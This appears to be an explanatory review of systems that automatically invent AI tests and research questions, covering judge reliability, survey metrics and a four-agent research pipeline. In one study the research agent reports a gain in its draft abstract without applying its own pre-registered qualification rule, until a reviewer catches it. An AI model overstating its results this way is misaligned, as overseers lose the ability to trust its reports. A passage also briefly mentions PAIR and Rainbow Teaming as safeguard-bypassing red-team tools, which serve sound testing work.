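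The number of tasks a scientist model produces can change for reasons unrelated to its ability to invent them. Dai and colleagues replaced the scientist in AC/DC, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with the newer and larger Qwen3-235B without changing the prompts or settings. The newer model produced 555 tasks, compared with more than 1,000 for the older one, because it often reached the limit on response length before finishing its code. Dai and colleagues expect it to do better with settings chosen for it. Automated Capability Discovery also limits each response to 1,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words), which would presumably reduce a wordy scientist's count in the same way.

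Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that the results are stable. They ran GPT-4o against itself three times with different random seeds, for 500 rounds each, and the three sets of tasks landed in roughly the same places on the map. They conclude that the system produces a stable "capability signature" for a given subject. Each run was a tenth as long as the main one, and the comparison is by eye.

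The longer runs also suggest that the signature depends more on the scientist than on the subject. GPT-4o wrote similar kinds of tasks for itself and for Llama3-8B, and kept nearly the same number for each, although the two subjects differ greatly in ability. Claude wrote very different tasks for GPT-4o. A developer who wanted to compare two subject models by their signatures would therefore have to use the same scientist for both, and would still see mainly the areas that this scientist tends to explore.

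### The capability report

Because 1,330 task families are too many to read through, the system also writes a report about them. For each cluster, the scientist model receives the tasks, the subject's answers and the success rates. It picks up to three surprising successes and up to three surprising failures, explains why each is surprising, and writes a short analysis of the cluster. It then merges these analyses into an overview with sections on strengths, failures and patterns in the numbers.

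One surprise in the report on GPT-4o is an origami task, in which the model had to read a series of folds and describe the paper after undoing them all. GPT-4o correctly answered that the paper would be a flat square with creases in the shape of an asterisk. The report presents this as evidence of strong spatial reasoning. However, GPT-4o passed only about three-quarters of the task families in the spatial manipulation cluster, well below its average.

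Other conclusions rest on equally few examples. GPT-4o passed 19 of the 21 families in the mathematical proof cluster, slightly above its overall rate, but the overview lists proof among the surprising failures and refers to weaknesses in "generating basic mathematical proofs". The procedure makes this kind of mistake likely, because the scientist first looks for surprising examples and then has to write "detailed and long" analyses of what they reveal. The success rates in the report are more informative than the explanations around them.

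Choosing the surprising examples was hard for people too. Lu and colleagues asked online participants with experience of language models to mark surprising results, and they marked about 37% of them, too many to be useful as a filter. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising did not match the researchers' own views either, so the researchers chose the paper's examples by hand. They also searched the web to check that GPT-4o had not memorised the answers.

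That check was not perfect. One of the chosen successes is a version of Einstein's riddle, in which the reader works out who lives in which of five houses. Lu and colleagues describe it as a new variant that they could not find online. But the clues in their appendix are almost word for word those of the well-known zebra puzzle, including the cigarette brands, and the answer is the same, so GPT-4o may have either solved the puzzle or remembered the answer. The team recommends using the system alongside existing tests and having people review its reports.

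### Newer models

All of these results come from 2024 models. In the instructions for their code, Lu and colleagues specify the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The failures on text changes and short sums are weak evidence about the models that people use in late 2026. Lu and colleagues named reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, as an especially promising next target, both as subjects and as better scientists.

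*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) is the closest published work to a rerun, though it keeps only the task format and drops the open-ended search. It uses o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, as the scientist and confines it to mathematics. The model listed ten areas and 78 capabilities within them, then wrote problems and solutions for each capability. It then removed the problems whose solutions it judged to be wrong, which left 8,529.

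OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the models tested. The OpenAI model was slightly ahead in geometry and probability, and the Anthropic model in linear algebra and differential equations.

Afkanpour and colleagues use about 109 problems for each capability, while Automated Capability Discovery uses two tasks per family. Two tasks are enough to reveal a strange failure, which was Lu and colleagues' goal, but too few to estimate how good a model is at, say, legal drafting. The larger sets give a steadier estimate, but of a narrower skill, because many of the problems within a capability turned out to be similar in structure or concept.

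## Can the invented tests and their scores be trusted?

The pass rates from Automated Capability Discovery are informative only if its tasks make sense and its scores are right. To check both, Lu and colleagues surveyed people about the run in which GPT-4o tested itself.

### The human survey

The survey ran on the online platform CloudResearch and also collected the opinions on surprising results. For each task, participants read the description, the capability it was meant to measure and the full instructions. They then judged whether the instructions made sense and fitted the description, and rated the difficulty on a five-point scale. After that, they read GPT-4o's answer and judged whether it completed the task. They could answer "unsure" for both judgements.

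Participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86. When the two differed, the automatic scorer had usually passed an answer that the participant rejected, a slight bias that earlier research on AI judges also found. Agreement was reasonably high on most tasks but fell on those that participants rated "Very Difficult".

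An F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answers the judge passed that people also passed, and recall is the share of the answers people passed that the judge also passed. The made-up example below covers 100 answers.

| | People pass the answer | People reject the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 73 | 16 |
| Judge fails it | 7 | 4 |

Precision is 73 out of 89, or 0.82, and recall is 73 out of 80, or 0.91. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.82 × 0.91 / (0.82 + 0.91) = 0.86. This matches the survey's F1 score, but the judge in this example catches only 4 of the 20 answers that people rejected. F1 leaves out the answers that both the judge and people reject, so it can be high even when a judge is poor at spotting failures.

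A judge that passed all 100 answers would do slightly better on this measure, with a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. In the real run, GPT-4o passed 89% of its task families, and participants were only slightly stricter than the automatic scores. If participants accepted at least three-quarters of the answers, a judge that passed everything would have scored at least the reported 0.86. The score is therefore weak evidence that the system can detect failures, and detecting them is much of the reason for running it.

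The results by difficulty add to the doubt. Participants accepted a much smaller share of answers on tasks they rated harder, while the automatic pass rate stayed about the same. Either the AI judge is too generous on hard tasks, or people are too suspicious of answers they find hard to follow. The first explanation seems more likely, because a model should normally fail hard tasks more often than easy ones, but the survey doesn't show which is right.

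### What a paid participant can check

Lu and colleagues paid participants 25 cents a task, which worked out to $15.79 an hour on average, so each task took about 57 seconds. That is enough time to notice that a story has no ending or that an answer ignores the requested format, but not to check a mathematical proof or a contract, even for a participant with the right training, and the survey did not select for training. If a wrong answer reads well, both the participant and the AI judge could miss the error, and the survey would count this as agreement.

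The survey cost $329.25, including the platform's fees. At 25 cents a task, that pays for at most 1,317 ratings, slightly fewer than the 1,330 families in the collection. So either most tasks had only one rater, or the survey covered only part of the collection.

The validity question is also narrow, because a task can make sense without having a definite answer. One task gives the pattern `#-##-##--` and asks for the next three symbols. The request is clear, but the pattern doesn't determine which three come next. GPT-4o replied with eight symbols, which is wrong under any interpretation. If it had replied with three, its score would have depended on which continuation the scientist model treated as correct.

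The AI judge also has a lot of discretion. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then answer yes or no. The scientist can add criteria, including an expected answer, but doesn't have to. Without an expected answer, the judge has to work out for itself whether the response is correct.

Lu and colleagues print two cases in which the judge failed a correct answer from GPT-4o. One answer gave the volume of a cone with its top cut off (490π/3 cubic units), and the other solved a quadratic equation. Lu and colleagues suggest that such mistakes can come from the way the program extracts the answer. The instructions for the cone problem required "a detailed solution with all necessary steps", but the judge is given only the text after the word "Answer", so it may have failed the answer for lacking steps that GPT-4o had written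 earlier. In the survey, however, the judge was more often too generous than too strict.

### A showcased success that doesn't add up

An example of excessive generosity appears among the paper's successes. Lu and colleagues present it as a case of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views:

- **Front:** a square base, 4 units along each side, with a triangle 3 units high on top of it.
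- **Side:** a rectangle 4 units wide, also with a triangle on top. The height, counting the triangle, is 5 units.
- **Top:** a square, 4 units on each side.

Read literally, the front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, so the object is 7 units tall, but the side view makes it 5 units tall. The views agree only if the "base" in the front view means the object's footprint and not the square. The object is then a block 2 units high with a pyramid 3 units high on top.

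GPT-4o described a square pyramid 3 units high, resting on its base, but gave the total height as 5 units. It left out the block, which accounts for the other 2 units of height and 32 of the object's 48 cubic units. A plain pyramid would also look like a triangle from the side, not like a rectangle with a triangle on top.

GPT-4o wrote this task, answered it and probably scored it too, since a free-form description is hard to mark with code. When one model does all three jobs, it is likely to make the same mistakes in each. If it misses a conflict between two views while writing the task, it may well miss it again while marking the answer. A single case can't show how often this happens. The researchers chose this example by hand, so people overlooked the problem too.

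A different kind of error affects the examples from the run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist. Lu and colleagues print four of them in full, and in three the answer doesn't match the instructions above it. In one example presented as a success, the task asks for a language for the Resonants, a species that uses echolocation under water, but the answer describes the Chromavores, who live on a gas planet and communicate through quantum states. In another, also presented as a success, the task asks for a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, but the answer discusses a different one, Ithkuil.

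The paper presents the third as a failure to follow instructions. GPT-4o had to turn letters into ten colour words and encode "THE QUICK BROWN FOX", but its answer used ten animals. It encoded all 16 letters correctly under its own animal key. Each family contains two tasks, so GPT-4o was probably answering the other one, about animals. The paper's main text includes a shorter answer about the Resonants that does fit its task, which suggests that the team mixed up answers when preparing the examples. If the mix-up happened earlier, the program may have scored some answers against the wrong task. Either way, the cipher is poor evidence that GPT-4o ignores instructions.

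### Checking the answers first

A later system, ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems by using only questions with a definite answer. A model writes each question along with a reference answer, which it can check by searching the web or running Python code. An AI judge then only has to compare the tested model's answer with the reference. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers.

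ProbeLLM also searches for failures more deliberately. It starts with questions from existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and builds a tree in which each new question grows out of an earlier one. It has two ways of adding a question. "Macro" steps give the writer a sample of the topics covered so far and prompt it for something different, while "Micro" steps vary a single question, for instance by changing a name. To choose which question *v* to extend next, the program gives each candidate a score:

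score(*v*) = *p*(*v*) + β · √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of *v*'s follow-up questions that the subject got wrong, *N*(*v*) is how many times the program has extended *v*, *u* is the question that *v* came from, and β is a setting. The first term favours questions that have led to failures, and the second favours questions that the program has rarely extended.

The program then groups the failures. It embeds each question together with a short description of what went wrong, so questions on different topics can end up in the same group if the subject model made the same kind of mistake. To describe a group, a model reads a few typical failures and a few borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the subject model answered correctly. These pairs help show where the weakness stops.

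Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 500 search steps each. On the five starting benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B failed 71% to 90% of the questions written for it, and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b failed 31% to 46%. Because the search targets questions that cause failures, these are not the error rates ordinary users would see. ProbeLLM also found more groups of failures than the benchmarks alone: 19 compared with 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 11 compared with 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, 32% to 51% of the failures fitted no group in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure.

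Five computer science students, four doctoral and one undergraduate, checked samples of the output and agreed with every verdict of the AI judge that they reviewed. In another test, they saw four failures from one group and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. So marking against a reference answer seems much more reliable than marking without one.

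The remaining weakness is the reference answers, 93.6% of which the annotators accepted as correct. Wrong reference answers matter most for strong models, which fail fewer questions. In a comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions written for it, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered those questions correctly, about a fifth of its recorded failures would be errors in the test. The search could make this worse, because it may treat a question with a wrong reference answer as a promising place to find more failures.

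The same problem may appear when a different model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 46% of those written by an older, weaker 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM works with different writers, and it does find failures with both. But the weaker writer probably makes more mistakes in its reference answers, which would raise the apparent failure rate.

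Strong models also tend to fail on questions that are harder to check. One of GPT-5.2's few remaining groups of failures concerned hyperfine splitting, a fine detail in a type of spectroscopy. Computer science students can compare a reference answer with the evidence provided for it, but few could tell whether that evidence is relevant.

### Using the tests to choose models

AC/DC invents tasks and uses them to choose among merged models. If the tasks measure real abilities, the chosen models should also do well on tests that people wrote, so the tasks can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion of them. Dai and colleagues used the invented tasks to pick groups of three or eight models, then tested those groups on standard benchmarks.

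The main measure, coverage, is the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. Averaged over four model families, the chosen groups beat a single general model with the same number of attempts by about 2%. For groups of eight, evolving the tasks together with the models gave 3.6% more coverage than using a fixed set of invented tasks. These results suggest that performance on the invented tasks gives some information about ability beyond those tasks.

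The gains are small, though, and coverage is a generous measure because only one model in the group has to be right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, three models guessing independently at random will include the right answer 58% of the time, so a group can gain coverage just by disagreeing more. When the group had to settle on one answer, its advantage over the single general model shrank to about 1%, and groups of three did worse than a single much larger model.

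Dai and colleagues also had three expert reviewers rate 47 invented tasks and 49 benchmark tasks. The reviewers rated 97.8% of the invented tasks as correct. They rated 68.9% of the invented tasks as unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10.2% of the benchmark tasks, and 37.8% as creative, compared with 6.1%. The invented tasks had already passed several filters. AC/DC discards every task that no model can solve, which removes many broken tasks but also prevents it from revealing a weakness that all its models share.

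The percentages and their margins of error are consistent with a total of 45 ratings for the invented tasks, or about one per task. If so, the reviewers divided the tasks between them, and the study can't show whether two experts would agree about the same task. Dai and colleagues report strong agreement because a statistical test found no significant difference between the reviewers on correctness or novelty, but with so few ratings the test could detect only large differences. The results are encouraging but need to be confirmed in a larger study.

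### Looking for gaps inside the model

All of these systems depend on a model to generate the tests, so they can miss whatever the model leaves out. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a list of concepts taken from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, and an automatic method labels it in words.

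When the model reads a benchmark question, some of these concepts become active. A concept that is rarely active across a whole benchmark is one that the benchmark hardly touches. To measure performance on a concept *c*, Bohacek and colleagues average the model's scores, giving more weight to questions in which the concept is more active:

P(*c*) = Σ *m*(*i*) · *s*(*c*, *i*) / Σ *s*(*c*, *i*)

In this formula, *m*(*i*) is the model's score on question *i*, from 0 to 1, and *s*(*c*, *i*) is the concept's average activity in that question. Suppose a concept has an activity of 0.6 in a question the model gets right and 0.2 in one it gets wrong. The concept's score is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

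The method was applied to Llama-3.1-8B and ten benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. The most covered concepts included English football and the start of a new conversation. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts entirely, among them "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and several about regulation. Llama-3.1-8B scored worst on concepts such as politely refusing inappropriate requests, and best on coding and expressing willingness to help. Applying the method to a different model showed that SWE-Bench, a popular benchmark of real programming problems, has few problems involving compilers or computer security.

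These scores can mislead. Bohacek and colleagues point out that a concept can score badly because it happens to appear in the hardest questions. A concept can also be active in a question that doesn't test it. "Image contrast adjustments" came up as a weak area for Llama-3.1-8B, which can't process images, because text about photo editing had activated it. The method also relies partly on a model's judgement, since Gemini 2.5 Flash chose which of the missing concepts a given benchmark should cover.

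The results are fairly stable. In 100 repetitions, each of which left out a random 20% of the questions, the performance scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Using the internal concepts of another model, Gemma 2 2B, produced similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. The main limit is that the list can't include concepts the model doesn't represent. The method works on any text-based benchmark, so a researcher could also use it on an archive of invented tasks to find what the scientist model never tested. Bohacek and colleagues suggest using the list of neglected concepts to generate new test questions.

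### When a person names the behaviour

In many automated testing tools, a person specifies the behaviour or subject to test, and the model only writes the tests. Rainbow Teaming, for example, generates varied prompts meant to make a model behave unsafely, and PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it gets past a model's safeguards. The mathematics evaluation by Afkanpour and colleagues gave the model more freedom, since people chose only the subject.

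Scoring is easier when a person names the behaviour to test, because that person decides what counts as a failure before the model writes any tests. The judge then has one definite question to answer, such as whether the subject model gave harmful instructions. The results of two subject models are also easier to compare, because both face tests of the same behaviour. Lu and colleagues object that such tools can't reveal capabilities that nobody has thought of. They are right that a person has to think of the behaviour first, but the tests can still reveal unexpected ways of producing it.

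Huang and colleagues show how much the result depends on the definition of failure. They adapted PAIR to ordinary benchmark questions. Whenever Llama-3.1-8B answered a question badly, PAIR wrote a new one based on it, stopping after three rewrites or once the model answered well enough. They report a final attack success rate of 90% to 99% for PAIR, depending on the benchmark, but the model's error rate over all the generated questions was only 35% to 46%, compared with 71% to 90% for ProbeLLM. They present the comparison only as a point of reference, because PAIR was designed to break through safeguards, not to map a model's weaknesses. A developer who already knows which behaviour would be dangerous has good reason to test for it directly, and can use open-ended probing to look for other problems.

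## How much of the research question does the system really choose?

With automated scientists, too, people fix some choices in advance, but the number varies widely. The table below applies Fujimura's three decisions (the area, the question and the outputs to show) to six systems. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's system for proposing hypotheses. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyses scientists' datasets, and *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tries to beat published machine-learning methods.

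| System | Area | Question | Outputs to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | People name a subfield or a workshop's theme | The system proposes ideas; in the workshop trial, people kept 3 of 161 | People pick the papers |
| Co-Scientist | A scientist states a research goal and can add constraints or ideas | The system proposes and ranks hypotheses for that goal | Experts pick hypotheses to test in the laboratory |
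| Kosmos | A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset | The system chooses the analyses | The system writes three or four reports a run; its developers highlight seven discoveries |
| Jr. AI Scientist | People supply a paper to improve on | The system proposes the improvement | Fujimura gives no details |
| ScientistTwo | People supply a problem from a published paper | The system lists the method's limitations, proposes fixes and picks the best one | The developers report results for all 107 problems |
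| Fujimura's system | A person writes one or two sentences | The agent writes the candidates and selects one | Fujimura reports every counted run |

In one test of Co-Scientist, researchers asked it how a kind of mobile genetic element, which can carry antibiotic resistance, comes to exist in so many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not published it, and the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs. This is a good test of whether a system can answer a hard question, but the researchers chose the question. ScientistTwo always works on the same kind of question, which is how to outperform a given paper's method on that paper's benchmarks. Kosmos has a little more choice. Given data on mouse brains and the goal of explaining why cooling protects them from injury, it compared many chemical pathways and chose to focus on the one that recycles the building blocks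 of DNA and RNA.

The human filtering also varies. Yamada and colleagues chose which of The AI Scientist's papers to submit using three criteria: whether the idea fitted the workshop's theme, whether the code ran and implemented the idea correctly, and whether the manuscript was formatted correctly. None of these depends on how good the results looked, so the filter probably exaggerated the system's ability less than choosing the most impressive papers would have.

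Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, left more of the choice to the agents than the developers of most of these systems did. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a scope, sometimes one topic and sometimes a whole field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming (a branch of optimisation). The agents had a standing instruction to make real progress and not stop, and they chose the problems themselves. But the scopes were close to the two researchers' own work or their colleagues', and the researchers decided when the agents should write a paper and which of the agents' candidate topics it should cover. Gusev and Bernal Neira also point out that the agents find their problems in the papers they can access, so the coverage of those papers limits what the agents can work on.

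### Four agents and one long instruction document

Fujimura's study, from October 2026, is the most useful one for separating the system's choices from people's, because it records the candidate questions as well as the finished papers. Each run uses four agents:

- **Management agent (Claude Opus 5.5):** starts the session, restarts it after usage limits and passes on the review. It gives no research advice.
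- **Research agent (GPT-6.1 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex coding tool):** chooses the question, does the study and writes the paper.
- **Critic (GPT-6 Astra):** comments once on the research agent's five leading questions.
- **Reviewer (Claude Opus 5.5 again, in a separate session):** reruns the study from its records and writes a review, and the research agent then has two hours to respond.

Fujimura approves the instructions and would decide any request for permission, but none came up in the five runs that count. The research agent has 12 hours to produce a draft, and all the local computing runs on one laptop.

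### How the research agent picks a question

The agent starts by writing down its first three questions, which it must label as obvious and score no higher than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. Next it lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, works out what each one allows people to do, and looks for people outside computer science who could now make a judgement they couldn't make before. From this it writes at least twelve more questions. No more than a third can come from one technology or one field, and no more than half can be the same type of study.

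It then puts each question through six checks:

| Check | A question fails if | Then the agent must |
|---|---|---|
| Decoration | the study would work just as well without the new technology | revise or discard it |
| Earlier use | someone has already applied the technology, or an existing method, to the same problem | revise or discard it |
| Built-in answer | the main result follows from definitions or from how the data were produced | revise or discard it |
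| Ground truth | there is no public ground truth for checking the AI's judgements | revise or discard it |
| Access | the agent can't use the technology or its published outputs | discard it |
| Decision | the agent can't name a decision that each possible answer would change | discard it |

The agent searches for earlier work on its top five questions, runs short feasibility trials on the top three, and scores every question from 1 to 5 on seven scales. The winner is the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. The maximum total is 25, and an obvious question can't get more than 22. Feasibility and strength of verification don't count toward the total, but a question that scores 2 or less for feasibility has to be narrowed and scored again before it can win.

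The checks and scores are the agent's own judgements, and nothing enforces them. In one run, the agent acknowledged in its selection record that its question could have been studied mathematically before 2024, but kept the question.

### Thirteen development runs

Fujimura developed the instructions, which were in Japanese at this stage, over 13 runs. After each run the management agent wrote an assessment, which led to the next version of the instructions. The table lists ten of the runs, with Fujimura's own classification of the candidate questions.

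| Run | Research model | What the instructions set | Candidates | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Sol | No field | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; problems of the "AI era" welcome | 9 of 16 on AI or AI tools | Errors in coding agents' editing tools |
| 5 | GPT-6 | Same | 8 of 11 on AI tools | The cost of forcing model output into a fixed format |
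| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | 15 of 18 on AI or research practice | Checks on scores reported in language-model papers |
| 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Same | 4 of 15 on AI or research practice | Reusing archives of learning curves |
| 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science, for people who work in the field | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Document retrieval |
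| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Same | 9 of 15 on computer systems | Caches for computing workflows |
| 11 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No fixed field; a hint about societal problems | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in drinking water |
| 12 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Same hint, starting from new technologies | 15 of 17 on societal problems | Forecasting from wastewater data |
| 13 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 15 of 15 on societal problems | Translating Japan's new weather-warning names |

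The largest shift came between runs 10 and 11, which used the same model in the same environment. For run 11, Fujimura removed computer science as the field and added a sentence that began "The research field is not restricted" and suggested themes such as finding societal problems with open data. Societal candidates went from none to 14 of 15. The same version also changed the intended readers and told the agent not to take its topics from the run's resource limits, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift. It is also unsurprising that an agent follows a hint that names a theme. Fujimura describes the change as a different area, not as more freedom.

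Instructions may also steer the question in ways their writer did not intend. In run 10, 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had limited the run's storage and computing time, and the agent seems to have turned these limits into research topics. The intended readers may matter as well. When a new version of the instructions named future research agents as the readers and stopped scoring questions for their link to the "AI era", Claude Opus 5.5 wrote mostly about language models and how research is done.

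The table also contains evidence that the model matters. The instructions about the area stayed the same between runs 7 and 8, but the research model changed from Claude Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, and the share of candidates about AI or research practice fell from 83% to 27%. Claude used Japanese institutions and data in 14 of its 15 candidates in run 13, while GPT-6.1 Sol, working from the same Japanese instructions in run 12, used them in none of its candidates.

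The wording of the instructions and the choice of model both seem to matter, but it's unclear from these runs how much each contributes, because other parts of the instructions changed in every version and each setting had only one or two runs. The agents also repeat themselves across runs. Seven of the candidates in run 10 closely matched candidates in run 9, though neither run had access to the other.

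### Five runs with the instructions frozen

For the evaluation, Fujimura translated the instructions into English, froze them and used GPT-6.1 Sol as the research agent throughout. The agent took 33 to 72 minutes to choose a question and 6.5 to 11.7 working hours to write a draft. Four of the five studies use satellite embeddings from AlphaEarth, a model that condenses a year of satellite observations of each place into a list of numbers.

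| Question | What changed after the critic's comments | Answer in the final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Can satellite embeddings screen for yearly changes in US tree cover? | The test became false alarms and misses in later years, instead of how smoothly the embeddings change | Corrections to the change scores gave no consistent improvement |
| What do published forecast summaries reveal about the chance that several places pass a temperature threshold together? | The comparison became the exact distribution of the number of places | Forecasts for single places leave wide bounds, but forecasts for every pair nearly settle the answer |
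| How should surveyors re-sample locations to estimate change in Swiss crop diversity? | Farmers' declarations replaced a computer-classified map as the reference | Revisiting the same places beat choosing new ones, but predicting no change did better still |
| How should mapmakers place training points to find small wetlands? | The agent added a control that used only images | Embeddings found more small wetlands than ordinary satellite images, but the gain did not transfer reliably |
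| Do embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water conditions? | The test became the gain over public data on terrain, surface water and drainage | The agent could not establish a gain |

The five runs produced 77 candidate questions, none of them about AI. By Fujimura's classification, all of them concern society or the environment. The largest groups were environment (17), disasters and water (14) and food and agriculture (12), and the smallest was cultural heritage (3).

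Despite this spread, the runs drew on the same few resources. The agent listed AlphaEarth and the weather model GenCast among its technologies in all five runs. Each run's first "obvious" question was about heat, and the last two studies used the same US wetlands inventory. To keep the runs apart, Fujimura used separate settings and told the agent not to read earlier results, but did not block access to them.

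The checks explain much of this convergence. The agent needs a recent technology whose outputs are public, plus a public record to test it against, and few resources offer both. In the last run, the question with the second-highest score was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it couldn't get the software's model. The checks that stop an agent from making claims it can't verify therefore also push it towards the streetlight effect. (The next section covers how far such systems converge when they produce questions in much larger numbers.)

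### What the critic and the reviewers changed

The critic made 21 to 26 points in each run, 119 in all, and the agent fully or partly adopted 89 of them. None changed which question the agent chose, but in every run they changed what the study compared or measured. In the study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method against the same classified map, so errors in the map would have gone unnoticed.

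The rules made a change of question unlikely. The critic saw neither the agent's scores nor its preferred question, and the agent could not base its choice on the critic's rankings or suggested topics. The agent could only rescore its own candidates. So the result is weak evidence that the critic agreed with the choices.

The reviewer reran all five drafts and reproduced their numbers. Its 40 findings were mostly about interpretation, and the agent adopted 29 in full and 11 in part. The only critical finding concerned the study of wetlands with similar water conditions. The agent had planned a control that replaced the real embeddings with shuffled ones, and the shuffled embeddings changed the results just as much. It had also written a rule in advance for qualifying its claims if this happened, but it reported a gain in the draft's abstract without applying the rule. After the review, the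 agent rewrote the main result to say that it had not established a gain.

Two of the reviewer's other findings cast doubt on the agent's own check for built-in answers, which both studies' questions had passed. In the tree-cover study, there was little to correct, so the correction's failure to help was largely predictable. In the temperature study, much of the result followed from the mathematics of a 50-member forecast.

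Two outside AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then read each final paper twice. They had web search and the information that an AI system had written the papers, but not the code or the records.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 10 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Correctness, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty, out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality, out of 5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
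| The research question itself, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Good enough for a workshop | Yes in all 10 reviews | Yes in 3, borderline in 7 |

In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The in-house reviewer had also scored novelty and generality low, so three different models rated the papers weak in the same areas. Fujimura has not calibrated any of these scores against human decisions and plans a separate human evaluation. The agreement is therefore more informative than the scores themselves, which would be hard to interpret even if the two outside reviewers had given the same overall score.

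Fujimura also departed from the plan registered before the evaluation, which was to run a pilot and then count the next five runs. After seeing three of the five, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as the first run and cancelled the last one. The pilot had used identical instructions, models and settings. It also received the lowest or joint lowest overall score from both outside reviewers, so including it didn't make the series look better. But only four runs followed the original plan, and nobody knows what question the system would have chosen in the cancelled run.

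### Whose question is it?

One reading of these results is that the agent's goals come from its instructions. When Fujimura replaced computer science with societal problems, the agent switched from studying caches to studying drinking water. The procedure then required a recent technology with public outputs, and the agent chose satellite embeddings four times out of five. On this reading, the agent only fills in the details, and the instructions explain why it studies wetlands.

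The other reading is that the agent chose freely within a wide area. The instruction document names no field or topic, so the agent had to find the crops and wetlands itself. It also wrote candidates in nine fields, dropped most of them and recorded why. Human researchers often work in an area set by a funder or supervisor, and people still credit them with their questions.

Both readings are partly right, but neither explains why the runs were so alike. A researcher whose first idea was always about heat would have a habit, whether or not anyone had restricted their area. The agent words the question and Fujimura chooses the area, but the choice of technology and data seems to come from the checks and from what the model already knows best. Fujimura claims only that leaving the question to the AI makes the person's remaining choice, that of the area, "small, explicit and testable". Here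 a model also influenced that choice, because its assessments contributed to the revisions of the instructions.

Measuring the model's share requires keeping the instructions fixed and changing the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, did this with ResearchArena, a simple set-up in which three coding agents received the same 13 areas of computer science and the same short guidelines. Each agent made three attempts per area, which gave 117 papers. The agents produced very different kinds of study:

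| Agent | New methods | Empirical studies | Benchmarks | Titles that are questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 46% | 46% | 8% | 10% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 13% | 87% | 0% | 28% |
| Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5) | 79% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The guidelines recommended starting from a problem, with examples such as "Current methods for X fail when Y happens. How can we fix that?" That example suggests developing a new method, yet Codex mostly wrote empirical studies, so the agent's own tendencies outweighed the hint. The comparison is weaker because each agent combines a model with different software, and because the researchers classified the finished papers, not the original ideas. An agent whose new method fails may end up writing an empirical study of the failure.

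All three agents also shared some habits, such as writing their experiments in Python even in areas like operating-system design, where C or C++ would be more usual. Changing the model would not reveal a habit that all the models share.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the model the same and changed the wording of its prompt. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People had set the problem and the scoring, so the copies chose only their methods. In one condition, each copy received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. In the other, the copies received no starting points and quickly settled on similar ideas.

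In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Claude to sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and tracked how evenly the agents were spread over them. Without hints, the agents crowded into a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The vague hints kept them apart and led to better results. On a scale where 1 means that the strong model does as well as it would if trained on correct answers, the agents with hints reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. The agents without hints got almost three times the human score. However, there was only one team of nine in each condition, and the agents shared their findings on a forum, so the crowding could have started with one early success that the others copied.

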